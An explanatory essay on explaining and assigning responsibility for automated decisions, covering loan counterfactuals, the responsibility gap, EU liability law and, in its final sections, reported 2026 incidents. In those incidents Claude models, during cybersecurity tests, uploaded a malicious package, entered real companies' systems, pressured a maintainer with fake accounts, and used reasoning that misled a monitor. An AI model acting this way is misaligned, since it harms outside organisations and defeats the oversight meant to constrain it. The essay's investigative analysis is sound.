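The applicant needs 5 more points, which could come from €5,000 more income, €10,000 less debt or two and a half more years in the job. The computer picks the smallest change after dividing each one by the typical spread for that factor. If the spreads are €8,000, €6,000 and three years, the results are 0.63, 1.67 and 0.83, so it picks the increase in income.

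The bank can find and confirm this without knowing anything about how its model works internally, because it only has to run the model again with a higher income, which takes a moment even for a network with millions of weights. Finding the *smallest* change can be very hard in the worst case, but an applicant can use any small change that works. Samek and colleagues were therefore wrong that only explainable systems can give people this kind of information.

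A counterfactual is the most useful of these explanations for an applicant who wants to change the outcome, but it assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant finds a new job that pays €40,000, the years in the job drop to zero and the score becomes 40 − 6 + 0 = 34, which is lower than before. The bank could also replace its model before the applicant tries again. The bank could help by promising to honour the stated condition for, say, six months.

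A single counterfactual can be nearly useless for contesting a decision. Suppose the applicant has repaid €10,000 of the debt but the bank hasn't updated its records. With the correct debt of €2,000, the score is 35 − 1 + 6 = 40, and the bank should have made the loan. A letter that mentions only income gives the applicant no reason to check the debt, whereas either list of main factors includes it.

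A bank can also choose which true counterfactual to mention. Another applicant with the same debt and job history might earn €40,000 but score 35 instead of 40 because the bank deducts 5 points for their postcode. The bank could send this person the same letter, since €5,000 more income would again be enough. But the applicant would also have got the loan with a different postcode, and a lawyer would want to know that. An American lender would have to list the postcode if it was a principal reason.

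The bank could instead give *a full account of the model*. For the formula above, this takes one line, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can check the result and work out every counterfactual. The CJEU's objection to complex formulas hardly applies to such a simple one. If the model is a large network, the weights are no use to the applicant, but an expert working for the applicant or for a court could use them to run the model on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. The bank could also let the expert run these tests without handing over the weights.

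Even the one-line formula doesn't show whether the bank is right to consider how long an applicant has been in a job. To answer that, people would need evidence about who repays loans, just as doctors needed to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma. None of the three explanations provides that evidence, though an applicant who asks "why?" may well be asking whether the bank's criteria are justified.

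For most people, the best letter would probably give the data the bank used and, for each item, the change that would have been enough by itself to alter the decision. The first applicant could then spot the outdated debt, and the second would see the postcode. The CJEU's suggestion about how far a change in someone's data would have altered the result can be read as describing this kind of letter. If companies read it as permission to send a single convenient counterfactual, it will do little to help people contest decisions, which the court considers the main purpose of the right.

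### Whether human deciders are any clearer

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that people often demand far more transparency from algorithms than from one another. Human brains are black boxes too, but when a judge or an official explains a decision, others accept an account of what that person believed, wanted and considered, without asking which nerve cells were active. Zerilli and his colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should usually be at a similar level.

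The reasons people give aren't always the real ones either. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and none mentioned the position. This looks a lot like what the language models did when they followed a hint and left it out of their reasoning.

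One reply is that people can question a loan officer, who may notice a mistake and reconsider. That is an advantage, although the officer's answers may be no more accurate than the shoppers' were. A better reason to hold a model to a higher standard is that it affects more people. If one of a bank's 200 loan officers is prejudiced against a postcode, an unlucky applicant can try another branch. If the bank's model has the same fault, every branch refuses the same people, and other banks may refuse them too if they buy scores from the same agency. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) also argue that humans and algorithms should meet different standards in some situations.

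People already expect human deciders to give reasons, so the objection is an argument against demanding full comprehension but not against demanding reasons. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch. The American rule seems fairer here, because an applicant needs reasons from a person just as much as from a model.

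It is reasonable to expect more from a model than from a loan officer in one respect, because a model is easier to test. A bank can run an application through the model twice, changing only the postcode, but a loan officer can't forget the first application and decide again.

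## Responsibility when a system causes harm

Someone injured by an AI system may want an explanation, but probably also wants to know who will pay. Samek and colleagues include this question in their legal argument for explainability. They conclude that future AI systems "will necessarily have to become more explainable" because lawyers may be unable to settle who is responsible for a black box's mistake.

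"Responsible" can mean several things. A company is *answerable* if it owes others an account of what happened. It is *at fault* if it did something wrong, such as skipping a test that a careful company would have run. It is *liable* if the law makes it pay. For example, an employer often has to pay for an accident its delivery driver caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

A Canadian tribunal has decided a case about a chatbot much like the shop's. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. Its answer implied that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline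 to pay him about C$650 in damages. Although the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, the tribunal found the airline at fault for not taking reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot's answers were accurate.

Liability therefore doesn't always require an explanation of the model. Neither does fault, which depends on what people knew and did, though an explanation can help to prove fault if it shows that a careful developer would have found the problem. An explanation matters most for answerability. Moffatt might have accepted "the chatbot was wrong and we have corrected it", but a family whose relative died would reasonably expect to learn why the system failed.

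### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would leave some harms for which nobody could fairly be responsible. He called this the responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and its makers and operators cannot predict this, even in principle.
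3. They therefore lack the control and foresight that responsibility requires.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that such behaviour causes.

Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. The gap he described covers legal liability as well as moral blame.

The argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Its maker no longer controls it, and its owner may not know what it has learned. Most of the networks in the earlier sections stop learning before anyone uses them, so developers can at least test the version that customers will get.

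The usual reply is that people are responsible for choosing to build, test and deploy a system, even if they can't predict its particular actions. Dog owners know that dogs bite, even if they can't predict whom their own dog will bite. Similarly, the shop's owner can't know which customers will get a false promise from the chatbot, but can estimate from trials how many will, and then decide whether to launch it, warn customers or set aside money for refunds.

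This reply seems right about most cases, because blame rarely requires anyone to foresee the exact harm. Accepting ignorance as an excuse would also give companies an incentive not to examine their models. Ignorance is a poor excuse when the company could have found the problem with a test as simple as the one for asthma in the pneumonia model.

The reply doesn't close the gap completely. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly, warns its customers and monitors its use, but the model still kills someone in a way no expert had foreseen. The company is answerable, and the law may make it pay, but it is hard to say what it did wrong. The same can happen with a new drug. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", because people may want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. An explanation of the model can't identify a culprit in such a case, though it may help to establish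 that nobody was at fault.

### Paying without proof of fault

Courts dealt with missing explanations long before neural networks. In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a dealer's window in Liverpool. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows without carelessness, so the dealer had to provide an innocent explanation or pay.

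Strict liability goes further by removing the need to prove fault. Under the EU's 1985 rules on defective products, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The usual argument is that the manufacturer profits from the product, can insure against accidents and is best placed to prevent them. None of this depends on whether the manufacturer could have predicted the accident, so strict liability avoids Matthias's first premise.

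The EU has revised these rules in Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, so a company can't easily avoid liability by blaming what the product learned.

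Proving a defect in a network could still be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants in two main ways. First, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Second, the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply with that order, if the product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

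The presumption that matters most for black boxes applies when disclosure isn't enough. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if

- the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and
- the claimant shows that they are likely.

The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. It adds that claimants shouldn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

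### An injury claim with and without the presumption

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys a new program that rates the risk of pneumonia patients. It rates a woman with asthma as low-risk, the hospital sends her home, and she suffers lasting lung damage. Suppose also that 20 percent of asthmatic patients sent home suffer such damage, compared with 5 percent of those in intensive care. Of every 20 patients who suffer it at home, about five would have suffered it in intensive care too, so there is a 75 percent chance that going home caused her injury. No one has to look inside the program to assess this part of her claim.

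She also has to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused her low rating. Without the presumption, her lawyer can show that the rating was wrong, but that doesn't prove a defect, because a good program also makes mistakes. The manufacturer can point to the program's excellent average test score. Her expert can't say which of the program's 300 inputs produced the rating, so she probably loses.

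*With the directive*, she first uses her medical records and published research on asthma to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the manufacturer to hand over its results. Among patients whom the program rated low-risk and hospitals sent home, 18 percent of those with asthma (18 of 100) suffered lung damage, compared with 3 percent of the others (300 of 10,000). These figures make it likely that the program underrates asthmatic patients' risk, but don't prove it, since the asthmatic patients may also have been older. If the court accepts that the network makes further proof excessively difficult, it presumes that the program was defective and that the defect produced her rating.

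The manufacturer can now try to rebut this presumption, for example by running her record again with asthma changed to "no". If the rating stays low, asthma may not have caused it, although the network could also have recognised asthma from her list of medicines. If the rating rises, the test has strengthened her case. The presumption gives the manufacturer a reason to explain its model, because the manufacturer loses if nobody can explain it.

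How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on the country's standard of proof. German judges normally have to be convinced to a very high degree, so having to show only that a defect is likely would be a big advantage there. Where claimants already win by showing that something is more likely than not, the presumption may add little.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can exclude this defence in some cases. A company with an opaque network may well raise this defence. It should fail in the asthma case, because a simple test would have revealed the defect, but it would be stronger for a fault that no known method could find.

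The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither a refused loan nor Moffatt's air fare would qualify. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People with purely financial losses therefore depend mostly on contracts, data protection law and national rules about fault.

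### Records and human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires companies to produce evidence that would help to decide who pays for harm, although the Act doesn't decide this itself. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires providers to tell organisations that use a system about its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and to enable them to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, ignore its output and stop it. Credit models and the other systems in Annex III don't have to meet these requirements until December 2027.

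None of these articles requires anyone to follow every calculation. A log might record that version 3.2 of the pneumonia program rated a patient low-risk at 14:05 and that a doctor accepted the rating. Someone could repeat the calculation later if the input and that version of the program had also been kept. The product directive gives companies another reason to keep logs, since its introductory text mentions the lack of a legally required logging function as a ground for presuming a defect.

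A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much investigators can learn from such records. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators found these serious design faults without having to explain why the network classified her as a vehicle.

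The car had a human operator, who was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The investigators had also blamed the company, partly for supervising its operators poorly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over. Article 14 could put more people in this position if companies appoint overseers without giving them the time or information to disagree with the system. It would be unfair to hold a loan officer responsible for a model's errors if the officer has 30 seconds for each application and no idea what the model misses.

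### Explaining the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Logs were also the main evidence in the largest published attempts to explain why AI models caused harm. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during "capture the flag" tests, in which a model has to obtain a secret piece of data from a target computer. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment mistakenly allowed it.

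The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct is an obvious weakness, but nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts, and the search did at least find the incidents Anthropic already knew about.

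In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the explanation and considered the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgement, admitting that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone. It instead attributed the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a task.

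Most of the support for this came from the model's behaviour. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in only 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this in its reasoning in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted against outside systems in roughly 45 percent of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of runs.

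These experiments are good evidence that the model's stated belief wasn't what made it continue. If it had been, changing the belief should have changed the actions.

Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have acted for a different reason. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise because its name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which the model interacted with the company's systems from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Clear limits would therefore do more to prevent another incident with Opus 4.7 than clearer signs that a target is real.

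Anthropic gave much less weight to evidence from inside the models. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, on 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them (19 percent), the descriptions indicated that something was real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state, because the method can produce false details. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience with them. That preference is slightly odd after July's mistake, and the edited replays seem a better basis for Anthropic's conclusions than either source.

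One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could. The reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated.

### Who was at fault in the incidents

Whether a human defendant knew that a target was real can matter a great deal. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. But asking what people did wrong doesn't require settling that disagreement, and the company's ordinary records were more useful for answering this question than the model's activations.

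An outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. The prompts stated that there was no internet access but didn't forbid using it or list the permitted targets. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had mostly relied on a single layer of defence and generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It has since added monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and it asks partners to phrase limits as instructions.

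Anthropic also reported that it had made two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal range and employees found that version much more usable, so the company released it. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The experiment doesn't measure exactly what the original exercises would have achieved, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

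Matthias's argument fits these incidents badly. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that Mythos 5 would upload a package to PyPI, and the company's tests before release gave no sign of anything so severe. But the company had already described milder forms of both problems in earlier models. People also decided what to train on, which version to release and how closely to watch the tests. A court could decide whether those decisions were careless without first explaining the network. The security company would probably have to prove carelessness to get compensation, since even in the EU the new product directive allows only individuals to claim.

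In a separate incident, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access. They found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had no instruction to avoid the internet, and that researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

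Anthropic and UK AISI both published inquiries on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs that had affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues, who conducted the inquiry for UK AISI, found invalid reasoning in their replications with Mythos 5 and similar results in models from other companies. Their experiments, which Anthropic didn't run, support Anthropic's September explanation.

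Both investigators had reasons to prefer some explanations to others, because Anthropic had trained the model and UK AISI had designed the test and turned on the internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the two analyses were nonetheless independent of each other, which makes their agreement more convincing. For the four earlier incidents, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with the evaluator METR for an independent investigation. The agreement gave METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.
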